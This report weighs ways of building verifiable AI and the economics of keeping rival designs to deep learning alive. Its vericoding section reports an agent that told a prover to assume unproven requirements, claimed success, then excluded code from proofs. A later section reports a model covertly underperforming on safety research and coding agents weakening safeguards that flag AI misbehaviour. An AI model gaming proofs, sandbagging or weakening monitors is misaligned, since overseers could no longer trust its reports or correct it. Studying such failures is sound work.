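Training a network to be easy to verify also lowers its accuracy. In one set of problems, a network sorted small photographs into ten categories and got 83.5% right. A verifier could prove that only 66.0% would still be classified correctly if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 got 57.2% right, and 35.5% were proven to stay right under changes of that size. Ordinary networks get well over 90% of these photographs right, so the loss of accuracy is much larger than for interpretable models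 of tabular data.

Language is also hard to verify because nobody knows how to specify every wording that shares a meaning. One set of verification problems concerns chatbots that must admit they aren't human when asked. Researchers generated different wordings of each question, used a language model to turn each wording into 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. The verifier then tries to prove that a network with 128 hidden units classifies everything in the box as asking whether the chatbot is human. An unusual wording could still fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or what the chatbot says next.

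The verifiers can be wrong. In 2026 the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Most tools also reason about exact numbers, while computers round them. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that broke a property on one machine but not on another. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) concludes that existing methods for verifying networks can't rule out faults in the software that runs the networks.

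The competition's organizers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Existing proof assistants will struggle with this, because just writing down a network can crash one (Daggitt, 2026).

### Building around a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a different approach. A "guaranteed safe" system has a world model that describes how its actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

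Suppose an AI controls the water level in a tank. In the world model, the controller halves the level's distance from its target every minute, and disturbances then move the level by up to 1 cm. The specification is that the level stays within 3 cm of the target. If the level starts within 2 cm, the controller brings it within 1 cm, and disturbances add at most 1 cm, so it is still within 2 cm a minute later. The same reasoning applies to every later minute, so the system always meets the specification.

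One objection is that the world model may be wrong. If disturbances can really reach 2 cm, two in a row could take the level from 2 cm off target to 3 cm and then 3.5 cm. The tank could then overflow even though the proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose making the model pessimistic where feasible. If the engineers allow for disturbances of 1.5 cm, they can still prove that the level stays within 3 cm. But if they allow for 2 cm, the proof fails unless they use a controller that cuts the error to a third each minute instead of to half. In a complicated environment, a very pessimistic model might leave the AI with no useful action that anyone could prove safe.

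The specification may be wrong too. If it only requires the water in a tank to stay near its target, it won't help when the water is poisonous. A general assistant is much harder to specify than a tank, because its surroundings include people, and we have no precise theory of which advice will harm them. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete, only detailed enough for the specification and the setting. This is a good reply for power grids and pumps, but a much weaker one for an AI that gives legal advice or runs a company.

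Engineers could use a neural network to learn a world model that is too complicated to write by hand, but then the guarantee depends on another opaque network. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns that accurate predictions don't establish safety, since errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that AI agents should learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version that verifiers can analyse, and measure the gap between the two. That would help in familiar conditions, but a gap that is small on past data may grow when conditions change.

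Proofs can cover only a description of the physical world, not the world itself. This broader objection to verification also applies to bridge design, and proofs about software have already made some physical machines safer. In a DARPA programme, software with formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The proofs did not cover the physical conditions in which the software ran. Engineers can also have a monitor compare what happens with what the model allows, and switch to a simpler backup if the two disagree.

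Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI relies on estimated probabilities instead of strict proof. It would have no goals of its own. It would generate theories that explain the available data, judge how likely each one is, and use them all to answer questions. It could block another AI's action if the estimated chance of harm was too high. This approach could cover many more situations than a proof can, but people would have to trust the estimates. It would be a new use of deep learning rather than a replacement for it, since neural networks would learn to produce the theories and the estimates.

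The largest test of the guaranteed-safe approach, the Safeguarded AI programme, has changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched it in 2024 under David Dalrymple to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on this restriction is now less likely.

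The programme has also moved £18 million from machine learning research to tools for formal modelling and proof. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said that it no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop the necessary AI capabilities, because it expected many of them to arrive soon anyway. Its first priority is now cybersecurity, and it is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

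ARIA therefore now relies on the dominant design to write the proofs. This was probably a sensible use of its money, given how quickly the leading models were improving. But it means one of the few public funders of a different approach has stopped paying for its own machine learning.

### Checking what an opaque model produces

A proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. As long as the checker is sound, people can rely on a proof it accepts, even if the AI that found the proof is untrustworthy and as opaque as any other.

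"Vericoding" means having an AI write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 12,504 specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, a programming language with a largely automatic prover, but only 27% of those in Lean.

They have improved quickly since. In CLEVER, a set of 161 small Lean problems, the AI must also write the specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to one that a person wrote. In the original tests, no system fully solved more than one problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, raised this to 59 with newer models. They traced many of the remaining failures to the human specifications, which were arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 problems. CLEVER's creators accepted all of these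 findings. On the problems with sound specifications, the best system succeeded up to 96% of the time.

Whole projects are harder to verify, because changing one part of a program can break proofs about the others. Ye and colleagues tested AI agents on 43 projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent fully solved 27 projects by August 2026, but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. Agents sometimes did better when they could write the program as well as the proof, since they could choose a simpler program that met the same specification and was easier to verify.

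*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) provides the most practical evidence. AI agents supervised by one engineer wrote about 76,000 lines of security software, including encryption and secure messaging. The engineer wrote none of the code or proofs. Supervision took about six hours for one component, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for similar work. That is a 40-fold reduction, or about 20-fold after counting time spent reviewing the work and preparing the agents' instructions. This is a single comparison, so the true saving could be quite different.

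For a few basic encryption methods, the proofs showed that the program computes the right answer. For most of the rest, they showed only that it never crashes from errors such as reading outside its memory.

Several faults survived verification. In one program, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for a secret key. The prover accepted the program because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the mistake became apparent only when the program failed to communicate with standard software. Proofs of this kind also can't show whether a program leaks a secret through the time it takes to run.

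The agent also cheated. When it couldn't prove some requirements, it inserted a command telling the prover to assume them, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, it began excluding code from the proof altogether. An automatic ban on exclusions would not have worked because some code has to be excluded, so a person had to check them.

Mathematics is the clearest case because the theorem is the only product. In November 2026 Anthropic published AI-found results, with proofs checked in Lean, about lattices, the mathematical structures behind encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The main result is a quantum attack on some lattice problems that is much faster than any previously known attack as the problems grow. The proof is equally valid whether or not anyone understands how the AI found it.

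In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers assessed what the result means for people who use encryption, which Lean could not determine. They found that breaking the current US standards with the new attack would take far more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical, though they expect the new attack to improve. Someone also has to compare the formal theorems with the published claims, because a correct formal proof doesn't establish that the two are equivalent, as Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) notes.

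### Comparing the three

| | Trained networks | World model and verifier | Checked output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Lower accuracy, and computing that can grow exponentially | Experts' time to model the surroundings | Writing and reviewing specifications |
| Range of tasks | Small networks, with properties stated as ranges | Machines whose behaviour engineers can model | Software, hardware designs and mathematics |
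| Guarantee | The network behaves as specified for every input in the range | The system is safe if the world model is right | This one program or theorem is correct as specified |

Of the three approaches, only checking the output already works with the most capable AI. It also gives the narrowest guarantee, because it covers a single product and not the AI that made it. A company that has checked a thousand programs has no proof about the next one until it checks that one too.

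All three depend on the specification. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification. CLEVER suggests that this risk is large, since half of its specifications were arguably wrong even though experts wrote them carefully.

### When is checking the output enough?

People don't need a verifiable AI when they can state everything they want from its output, check that output before anyone uses it, and discard it if it fails. A sorting program, a chip's multiplication circuit and a theorem all meet these conditions. The property objection to the completion conjecture is much weaker for tasks like these, because people can check the results even if they can't verify the AI that produced them.

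The same method can control some actions. In the earlier example of making sure that an AI will never shut down a power grid, the AI itself may not need to be checkable. An opaque AI could propose each switching operation, and a small verified program could reject any that might cause a blackout. People would then have the capability, as long as the program's model of the grid was accurate and the AI had no other way to affect the grid.

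Checking an AI system's output isn't enough when nobody can specify what a correct output would be. A doctor can't state formally what makes a diagnosis wise, and a negotiator can't define a good compromise in advance. People judge such work partly by following the reasoning behind it, which may not be possible with an opaque model. For such work, an interpretable model would help more than a proof.

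Verifying the product also fails when the worry is about the AI itself. An agent could write a flawless program and also copy the company's passwords. A proof about the program would not reveal this, because the copying is not part of the program. Strict limits on what the agent can reach would help, but the more useful an agent is, the more access people tend to give it. An AI that manages other people's money, staff or weapons over months has no single product to check, and the specification would have to cover everything the AI might do. Nobody can yet write such a specification, so for these tasks people would still need some way to understand or verify the AI itself.

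## Could advanced AI rebuild the neglected designs, or would it deepen the lock-in?

AI is making research labour cheaper, which should make many neglected designs practical to develop. But so far people seem to use it mainly to improve the designs that already dominate, which reduces the benefit of switching to alternatives.

### The hopeful argument

The hopeful argument is that designs stay neglected because developing them takes years of skilled work, and switching to them means rewriting software, retraining people and replacing equipment. AI can do much of this work cheaply, so designs that were too expensive to develop become affordable.

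In the earlier switching example, a gain worth 60 at a discount rate of 10% did not justify a total cost of 100. Suppose AI makes skilled labour ten times cheaper and leaves other costs unchanged:

| Rival design | Labour cost | Other costs | Total with AI | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly software | 80, falling to 8 | 20 | 28 | Switch |
| Mostly physical plant | 30, falling to 3 | 70 | 73 | Stay |

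The argument is therefore much stronger for a new kind of neural network than for a reactor. AI could speed up the design work for a molten-salt reactor, but someone would still have to run hot salt through the pipes for years to learn how fast they corrode.

AI should be especially good at converting old software to a new language or chip, because the old program defines the right answer. An AI can run both versions on the same inputs and correct any differences. AI agents have already written tens of thousands of lines of verified security software under one engineer's supervision. If they could also write fast code for unusual operations, they would remove the obstacle that Barham and Isard encountered with capsule networks.

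### How much research can AI do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

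Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the figures may overstate how much the agents improved. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The 25% figure is discouraging for rival designs, because an unusual network needs similar code before it can run fast.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of AI models made for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The measure is the length of the longest tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. On tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the figure has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in a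 little under two years.

AI does worse when the work requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. Much of the recent progress came from training that rewards a model for each success. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but not for choosing a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. Reviving a neglected design starts with that kind of judgement, because somebody has to decide that the design is worth reviving.

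People also still do most of the planning. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes an earlier OpenAI report in which high-level planning was only a small part of what agents did. Over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

AI could therefore already help a small team that believes in a neglected design, though not always cheaply. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. At the median rate, a team of five would spend about $2.9 million over 240 working days.

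### The bootstrap paradox

AI learns from the written record of the path science took. If that path missed the best theories, we might expect AI only to recombine second-best ideas. Mabrok calls this the bootstrap paradox and offers five replies. The replies concern scientific theories, but most apply to designs too.

The strongest reply is that the record also contains the neglected designs. An AI could search far more thoroughly than a person for matches between forgotten methods and current problems, like the match behind Taha's theory of lift. But it can't find tacit knowledge, and it would have to tell good matches from bad ones. Suppose it compares 1,000 forgotten methods with 1,000 open problems, and ten of the million pairs would work. If it wrongly recommends 1% of the others, the ten good ideas come mixed with about 10,000 bad ones. That hardly matters if a computer can test each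 idea in seconds, but if each needs a month in a laboratory, testing them all would take more than 800 years of work.

The record also contains the failures of current approaches, such as unsolved problems and unexplained results. Mabrok thinks an AI might find what these have in common and so locate the weak points of a theory. However, a problem may stay unsolved just because it is hard. One of Mabrok's examples is the prize problem about whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, always have smooth solutions. Mabrok suggests that the difficulty may come from treating a fluid as continuous when it is made of molecules. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution found by AI agents, so settling the question didn't require a different theory of fluids. But the solution showed that the equations allow speeds to become infinite under some outside forces.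 That can't happen in a real fluid, so the problem did mark a weak point in the theory.

Another reply is that AI might take an unfashionable idea seriously because it has no career invested in a particular method. This is only partly convincing, because AI learns from writing that contains people's judgments as well as their ideas. A model trained on many dismissals of symbolic AI may learn to dismiss it too. The people who decide what the AI works on also still have careers and customers to protect, which may steer them away from unfashionable ideas.

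Mabrok adds that AI can work with mathematical structures without the mental habits of someone trained in one tradition, and cites a 2021 study in which AI helped find patterns that mathematicians had missed. This argument is strongest in mathematics, because a proof checker accepts any correct proof, however unusual the method. But a new reactor design has to work with real materials, and people can't be fully sure that it does until they build one.

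The last reply, which Mabrok admits is speculative, is that AI could simulate other histories of science. It might, for example, develop physics from Leibniz's idea that space is only a set of relations between things. But an AI trained on physics as it actually developed might just restate that physics in unfamiliar terms. Researchers could instead train a model only on texts from before a certain date, but it would have much less to learn from.

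Even if AI can find the alternatives, somebody has to ask it to look. Mabrok says that most AI for science speeds up work within existing approaches, and warns that AI could become the most powerful cause of lock-in yet. In the switching example, if AI cuts the cost of the rival design from 100 to 50, switching becomes worthwhile because the gain is worth 60. But if AI also improves the dominant design, so that the rival's advantage shrinks from 6 a year to 4, the gain is worth only 40, which is less than the cost, and nobody switches.

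Mabrok would like people to build AI systems specifically for exploration, including some that match abandoned theories to open problems and some that challenge the assumptions behind research proposals.

### Is AI already narrowing science?

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and used a language model to identify the 310,957 (0.75%) that applied AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

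To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took samples of AI papers and of other papers, and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its most distant paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences they studied and in more than 70% of the subfields.

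The most likely cause they found was that scientists use AI where data are plentiful. This puts neglected designs at a disadvantage, since they are short of data almost by definition. An AI could learn from the operating records of hundreds of light-water reactors, but molten-salt reactors have only a few years of records.

These results compare AI papers with other papers, so they don't show that science as a whole has become narrower. Narrow papers can be added to a field without removing the broad ones, so the field narrows only if scientists give up other topics to do AI work, which the career rewards might encourage. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. The most common AI methods in their data include older tools for finding patterns, such as support vector machines, which can't develop a new design the way a research agent might.

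Bekkerman and colleagues instead followed whole fields over time and found little sign that language models had changed them. Topic diversity stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics after 2022, and its earlier decline in computer science did not speed up. Even vocabulary changed only a little, with 1,066 of 14,484 common words showing a clear shift in how often scientists used them.

Both studies could be right, because a small group of narrower papers would hardly affect the average for a whole field. Three years may also be too short for language models to change what scientists study. The data end in 2025, so they don't cover the much more capable research agents of 2026.

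### A simulated research community

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated 100 research teams working on the same problem, each with a strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions. In the main version, the value of each decision depends on nine of the others, so a choice that helps one team may hurt another. AI can advise on ten decisions, such as how to analyse data, but not the other ten, such as how to involve patients in a drug trial.

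In each round, a team can copy its most successful neighbour, try changing one of the decisions it has the expertise to explore, or ask the AI. The AI recommends the ten choices made by the team currently doing best. Teams keep a change only if it improves their results. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and compared it with a community that had no AI.

This uniform advice reduced the diversity of strategies in every setting, by 25% on average. It reliably improved the final results only when the AI's ten decisions were largely independent of the other ten, and mainly when teams used it in moderation. When the two sets of decisions were more closely connected, the advice helped little, and heavy use did harm because teams wasted rounds on recommendations that didn't fit the rest of their strategy.

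AI posed the greatest risk to skilled teams. Those that could explore 15 of the 20 decisions themselves progressed faster with AI at first, but often finished with worse results because everyone had settled on the same solution too soon.

Personalized advice, in which the AI told each team which single change would most improve its own strategy, worked much better. It helped under a much wider range of conditions, and with light use it kept diversity about as high as without AI, or slightly higher. Results improved further when teams spent their own time on the decisions the AI couldn't help with. Choosing at random among the top tenth of teams helped only when the two halves of the problem were largely independent.

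The personalized AI always identifies the best change, an assumption that Fazelpour and colleagues call highly idealized, although an AI that sometimes made mistakes produced similar patterns. A bigger limitation for our question is that the teams start with random strategies. The community is therefore diverse from the beginning, so the simulation shows how AI could create a monoculture but doesn't test whether AI could lead people out of one. The teams also never accept temporarily worse results, which people usually have to tolerate when they leave a dominant design.

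Uniform advice may harm AI research, because the field's chips, software and training methods depend heavily on one another. If most researchers ask the same few models what to try next, and the models recommend whatever currently works best, a design that needs different chips and software will rarely come up.

### Who gets the computing power?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is some of the best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most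 informative.

This acceleration mostly benefits deep learning. If a rival design stands still, the gap between them now grows about twice as fast.

Limited computing power keeps researchers from fully testing every idea. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed without a computing bottleneck rules out the strongest claims that a computing shortage will hold back progress. But Davidson thinks a shortage could matter later, especially if some new methods work only in ever larger training runs.

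Cheaper research labour could intensify the competition for chips by producing more ideas to test. If the number of promising ideas rose tenfold while computing power doubled, the share that could be fully tested would fall by four-fifths. Companies would probably start with the ideas most like those that already make money. OpenAI's researchers seem more willing to give up colleagues than computing power. In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the coding agents.

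Companies can redirect effort when they have a reason to. According to EconoTimes, the amount of safety and alignment work counted by OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because of a security incident in July. But most safety work probably aims to make existing models safer rather than replace them with another design.

### Would the AI do the work faithfully?

People who use an AI to develop a more trustworthy one have to trust the AI they already have. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as AI capabilities research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work. In October OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic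 AI behaviour.

People can test a successful design by running it, but a failure is much harder to check, because a design that can't work looks the same as one the AI didn't really try to build. If an AI reported that every readable alternative to deep learning had failed, people might wrongly give up on all of them.

As a precaution, researchers could include a design that people have already built and know to work, without telling the AI that it works. If the AI failed at that too, its other failures would be weak evidence that those designs don't work. Researchers could also give the same job to models from several companies, though models with similar training might share the same faults.

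### Before or after decisions that people can't undo?

For most technologies, a delay does no lasting damage. If AI makes molten-salt reactors practical only in 2060, people will have gone without them for some decades but can then start building them. A delay in developing alternatives to deep learning could do lasting damage, because people may by then have given deep learning systems control over weapons, infrastructure or further AI research and be unable to take it back.

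Progress in AI brings closer both the revival of neglected designs and the loss of the opportunity to revive them. An AI that can develop a rival to deep learning can also improve deep learning, which gives people more reason to put deep learning systems in charge. If AI doubles both the yearly chance of reviving a neglected design and the yearly chance of losing the opportunity, the design is no more likely to ever be revived.

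Mowshowitz says that naively extrapolating METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without needing people, less than a year away. Davidson now expects AI research to be fully automated sooner than before, but thinks it is far from inevitable that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

A rival design that needs its own chip would probably miss such a short window, because a new chip takes two to three years to produce, according to Hooker. AI could shorten the design stage, but a factory still has to make the chip. A rival that runs on existing chips, as Steerling does, is much more likely to be ready in time.

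People could also delay the irreversible decisions. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A slowdown would help a rival design catch up only if work on the rival continued at full speed, because slowing all AI research equally would leave the rival no closer to ready when the decisions came.

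## When is it worth paying to keep a rival design alive?

Keeping a rival design alive is worth the money when the dominant design might fail, the rival might be able to replace it, and reviving the rival from nothing would be slow or expensive. Private researchers will usually do too little of this, because most of the benefit would go to other people. Public funding could make up the shortfall, but officials may choose rivals badly.

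### Why the market neglects alternatives

Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2012) starts with a scientist who divides one unit of time between a technology now on sale and an alternative that nobody can sell yet. If the scientist spends a share $x$ of the time on the current technology, the chance of improving it is $h(x)$ and the chance of improving the alternative is $h(1-x)$. More time always helps, but each extra hour helps less than the one before.

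An improved technology is worth $w$, and the scientist can sell an improvement to the current one straight away. In the next period, demand switches to the alternative with probability $p$. There is also a probability $v$ that someone else builds on the scientist's work and takes the market. The scientist's expected income is

$$w\,h(x)\,[1+(1-p)(1-v)] \;+\; w\,h(1-x)\,p(1-v).$$

The first term is income from the current technology, which the scientist earns now and perhaps again later. The alternative earns money only if demand switches to it and nobody has improved on it by then.

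Society still benefits when somebody else builds on the work, because the product is then worth $w^2$. A planner who cared about total value would therefore add

$$w^2 v\,[(1-p)\,h(x) + p\,h(1-x)].$$

The table shows how much time the scientist and the planner would give the alternative if $w$ is 1.2, $p$ is one half and $h$ rises with the square root of time. The numbers are invented.

| Chance that someone else improves on the work | Scientist's choice | Planner's choice |
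|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 100% | 0% | 12% |

The faster a field advances, the less reason a scientist has to work on the alternative design, because by the time anyone can sell it, somebody else will be selling a better version.

Patents don't solve this, because the maker of a sufficiently original improvement owes nothing to the people whose work it builds on. Acemoglu notes that a system that rewarded all earlier contributors would require laser makers to pay royalties to Einstein. A partial remedy is to have researchers who differ in their abilities, beliefs and tastes, since some will work on the alternative even when it isn't profitable. For example, a few researchers kept working on neural networks while the approach was out of fashion.

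Acemoglu's full model, with many products and scientists, makes the case for diversity look weaker. If nobody is working on alternatives, moving a few scientists to them raises long-run growth only if demand switches to alternatives more often than scientists improve the current products. Few industries meet this condition. Petrol cars, for example, improved for a century before electric cars began to replace them.

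The two models differ because the two-period example assumes that the first hours spent on a neglected technology are extremely productive. Much therefore depends on whether neglected designs still have easy discoveries left. *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (Kortum 2012) gives a simpler model in which they do. If progress on the alternative is easy enough and people are patient, the planner puts every researcher on it.

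Kortum also doubts that competition keeps researchers away. Better electric cars needed a large group of battery researchers who could learn from one another, so the problem may have been "lack of a critical mass". If so, a very small programme could cost money every year and achieve almost nothing.

### Racing and crowding

Companies may also choose the wrong direction because they are racing. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, argue that firms hurry towards easy projects even when harder ones would be worth more. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, give an example in which a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug for the same disease is worth 6, but whichever comes second loses half its value. Inventing the vaccine first gives a total value of 13, and inventing the drug first gives 11. If the drug is quicker to develop,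 firms may still start with it, because each fears that a competitor will finish first.

More competitors make this worse, so a field can go further in the wrong direction as profits rise. Bryan and colleagues estimate that 74% more firms should have been working on Covid vaccines in the first half of 2020. Most of that gap arose because firms could not collect the full social value of a vaccine, and racing explains only a small part.

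Hopenhayn and Squintani show in *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) that researchers can crowd into the same problems even when they collect the full value. In their example, two researchers face one problem worth 3 and another worth 1. A researcher working alone has a 3/8 chance of solving either problem, and two working together have a 1/2 chance. Each expects 0.75 from joining the other on the more valuable problem and 0.375 from working alone on the less valuable one, so both choose the more valuable problem. Over two rounds, this produces an average value of 2.50, compared with 2.55 if they had split up in the first round.

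The loss in that example is small, though it reaches about 20% in one version of the full model. Patents don't help here either, because they give people rights over solutions but not over unsolved problems.

### What is a rival worth as insurance?

Suppose a programme to keep a rival alive costs $c$ a year. Each year there is a chance $f$ that the dominant design turns out to have a fault so serious that people must replace it. The rival has a chance $s$ of working as the replacement, and having it ready sooner would then avoid a loss of $L$. The programme is worth paying for if

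$$f \times s \times L > c.$$

The discount rate cancels out, because people pay the cost and enjoy the protection in the same years.

Suppose a programme to keep a rival design alive costs $20 million a year. The established design has a 1% chance of failing each year, and the rival has a 50% chance of working as a replacement. After a failure, each year without a replacement would cost $1 billion. If reviving the rival from nothing would take ten years and the programme cuts this to four, it saves $6 billion. The expected benefit is 1% × 50% × $6 billion, or $30 million a year, so the programme is worthwhile. A company that could collect only a tenth of that benefit would not fund the programme, because it would expect to gain $3 million a year and spend $20 million.

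The programme is worth less if it takes time to become useful. At a discount rate of 3%, a ten-year delay cuts the benefit by about a quarter, to roughly $22 million a year, only just above the cost.

There are also cheaper and more expensive ways to preserve a design. In this example, each year saved is worth $5 million a year:

| | Yearly cost | Benefit minus cost if revival from nothing takes ten years | Benefit minus cost if it takes four years |
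|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and data (saves one year) | $1 million | +$4 million | +$4 million |
| Small team with a working prototype (saves six years, or two) | $20 million | +$10 million | −$10 million |
| Full development (saves all ten years, or all four) | $300 million | −$250 million | −$280 million |

If revival is slow, keeping the small team is the best choice. If AI or better tools make revival quick, storing the documents and dismissing the team is better. Full development is worth its cost only when the stakes are much higher. It would be the best choice in both columns if each year without a replacement cost $100 billion instead of $1 billion.

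The calculation leaves out some benefits. A rival can supply ideas even if it never replaces the dominant design. The OECD essay *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016 by combining deep learning with an older method of searching through moves. Fully developing a rival would also show how good it is, which archiving it cannot do.

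The calculation also assumes that the rival doesn't share the dominant design's fault. A slightly different kind of neural network may be cheap to maintain but offer little protection against a problem common to all neural networks.

### Can researchers share results too quickly?

A community can abandon a good design because early results were unlucky and everyone heard about them. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman imagines four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who favour the new treatment test it. It is better, but both get results that count slightly against it, which would happen 16% of the time.

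After all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher puts the chance at only 46%. Everyone returns to the old treatment. Using it gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. Without hearing about the other bad result, the most optimistic researcher would still have put the chance at about 56% and run another test.

In Zollman's computer simulations, groups settled on the better treatment more often, but much more slowly, when each researcher saw only two neighbours' results than when everyone saw all the results.

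*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) found that limiting communication has this advantage only when the problem is very hard. In Zollman's model, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. When the new treatment's success rate was raised to 51%, limiting communication in a group of six improved the chance of a correct answer by only about two percentage points. At 53% the advantage disappeared. It also shrank when the group was larger or its members collected more data.

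The effect is therefore largest when the two treatments are almost equally good, which is when choosing the wrong one does the least harm. But a large difference can also be hard to detect if each test is small and noisy. Tests of neglected designs often are, because few people can afford large ones.

Rosenstock and colleagues advise against limiting communication in real research, since a community can't easily tell whether its problem is hard enough for such limits to help, and there are better ways to improve its results. But they think the benefit of keeping a variety of views for a while is robust. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews later work and similarly concludes that variety helps with difficult problems, both in models and in laboratory experiments, though some ways of maintaining it slow agreement or polarize the group. A funder could get much of the benefit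 without secrecy by promising a few teams several years of support, even if their first results are poor.

### The case against paying

Dividing effort between designs slows learning about all of them. If a design's cost falls by 20% whenever its makers double their experience, two designs that split the market equally will each cost 25% more than one design with the whole market. With four designs, each costs 56% more. This is a good argument against supporting every design equally but a weak one against a small programme, because giving a rival 1% of the effort would raise the dominant design's cost by only about 0.3%.

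Using the same design also makes it easier for fields to share ideas. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe how image researchers can now read papers on language without the special training this once required, because both fields use transformers. The OECD essay concedes that concentration might make AI research more efficient by keeping people out of dead ends.

Officials may also choose badly. According to the essay, they are tempted to exploit the technology that already dominates, and they often lack the expertise to judge alternatives. The task looks even harder in Bryan and Lemus's model, where a policy can correct the direction of research only if it accounts for inventions that people could have made but didn't. Officials can't learn much from famous mistakes either because, as Acemoglu points out, cases where more variety would have helped in hindsight don't show that it was a good bet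 beforehand.

Paul David called a related difficulty the problem of "narrow windows". A government can change the outcome cheaply only near the start, when it knows least about the options. In the earlier example of Arthur's model, an adopter who initially prefers A will choose B for a subsidy of just over 2 if nobody has adopted either. Once A has 200 users and B has 100, the subsidy must be more than 12. By then people know much more about A, but perhaps no more about B. A small preservation programme partly avoids the problem, because it keeps the choice open without requiring anyone to pick a winner.

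Some rival designs should lose their funding. If tests lowered the rival's estimated chance of working from 50% to 10%, the small team's expected benefit would fall from $30 million a year to $6 million, and the funder should close the team. The team would have an obvious reason not to report such results, so funders should agree in advance which results would end the programme, and have someone else run the tests.

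### What could funders do for AI?

The OECD essay recommends public computing and data so that universities depend less on companies. This would let more people do AI research, but might not change which designs they study. Most computing centres would probably buy the usual chips, which suit deep learning, and most researchers would use them for the kind of work that gets published. A public centre could do more for rival designs by reserving some of its computing time and programmers for them.

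Prizes work only if they reward what the rival is good at. Contests that score only accuracy, as DARPA's did, favour large neural networks. The essay suggests benchmarks that also measure weaknesses of deep learning, such as its energy use. A contest could also score how well people predict a program's mistakes, which would give interpretable models a chance to win.

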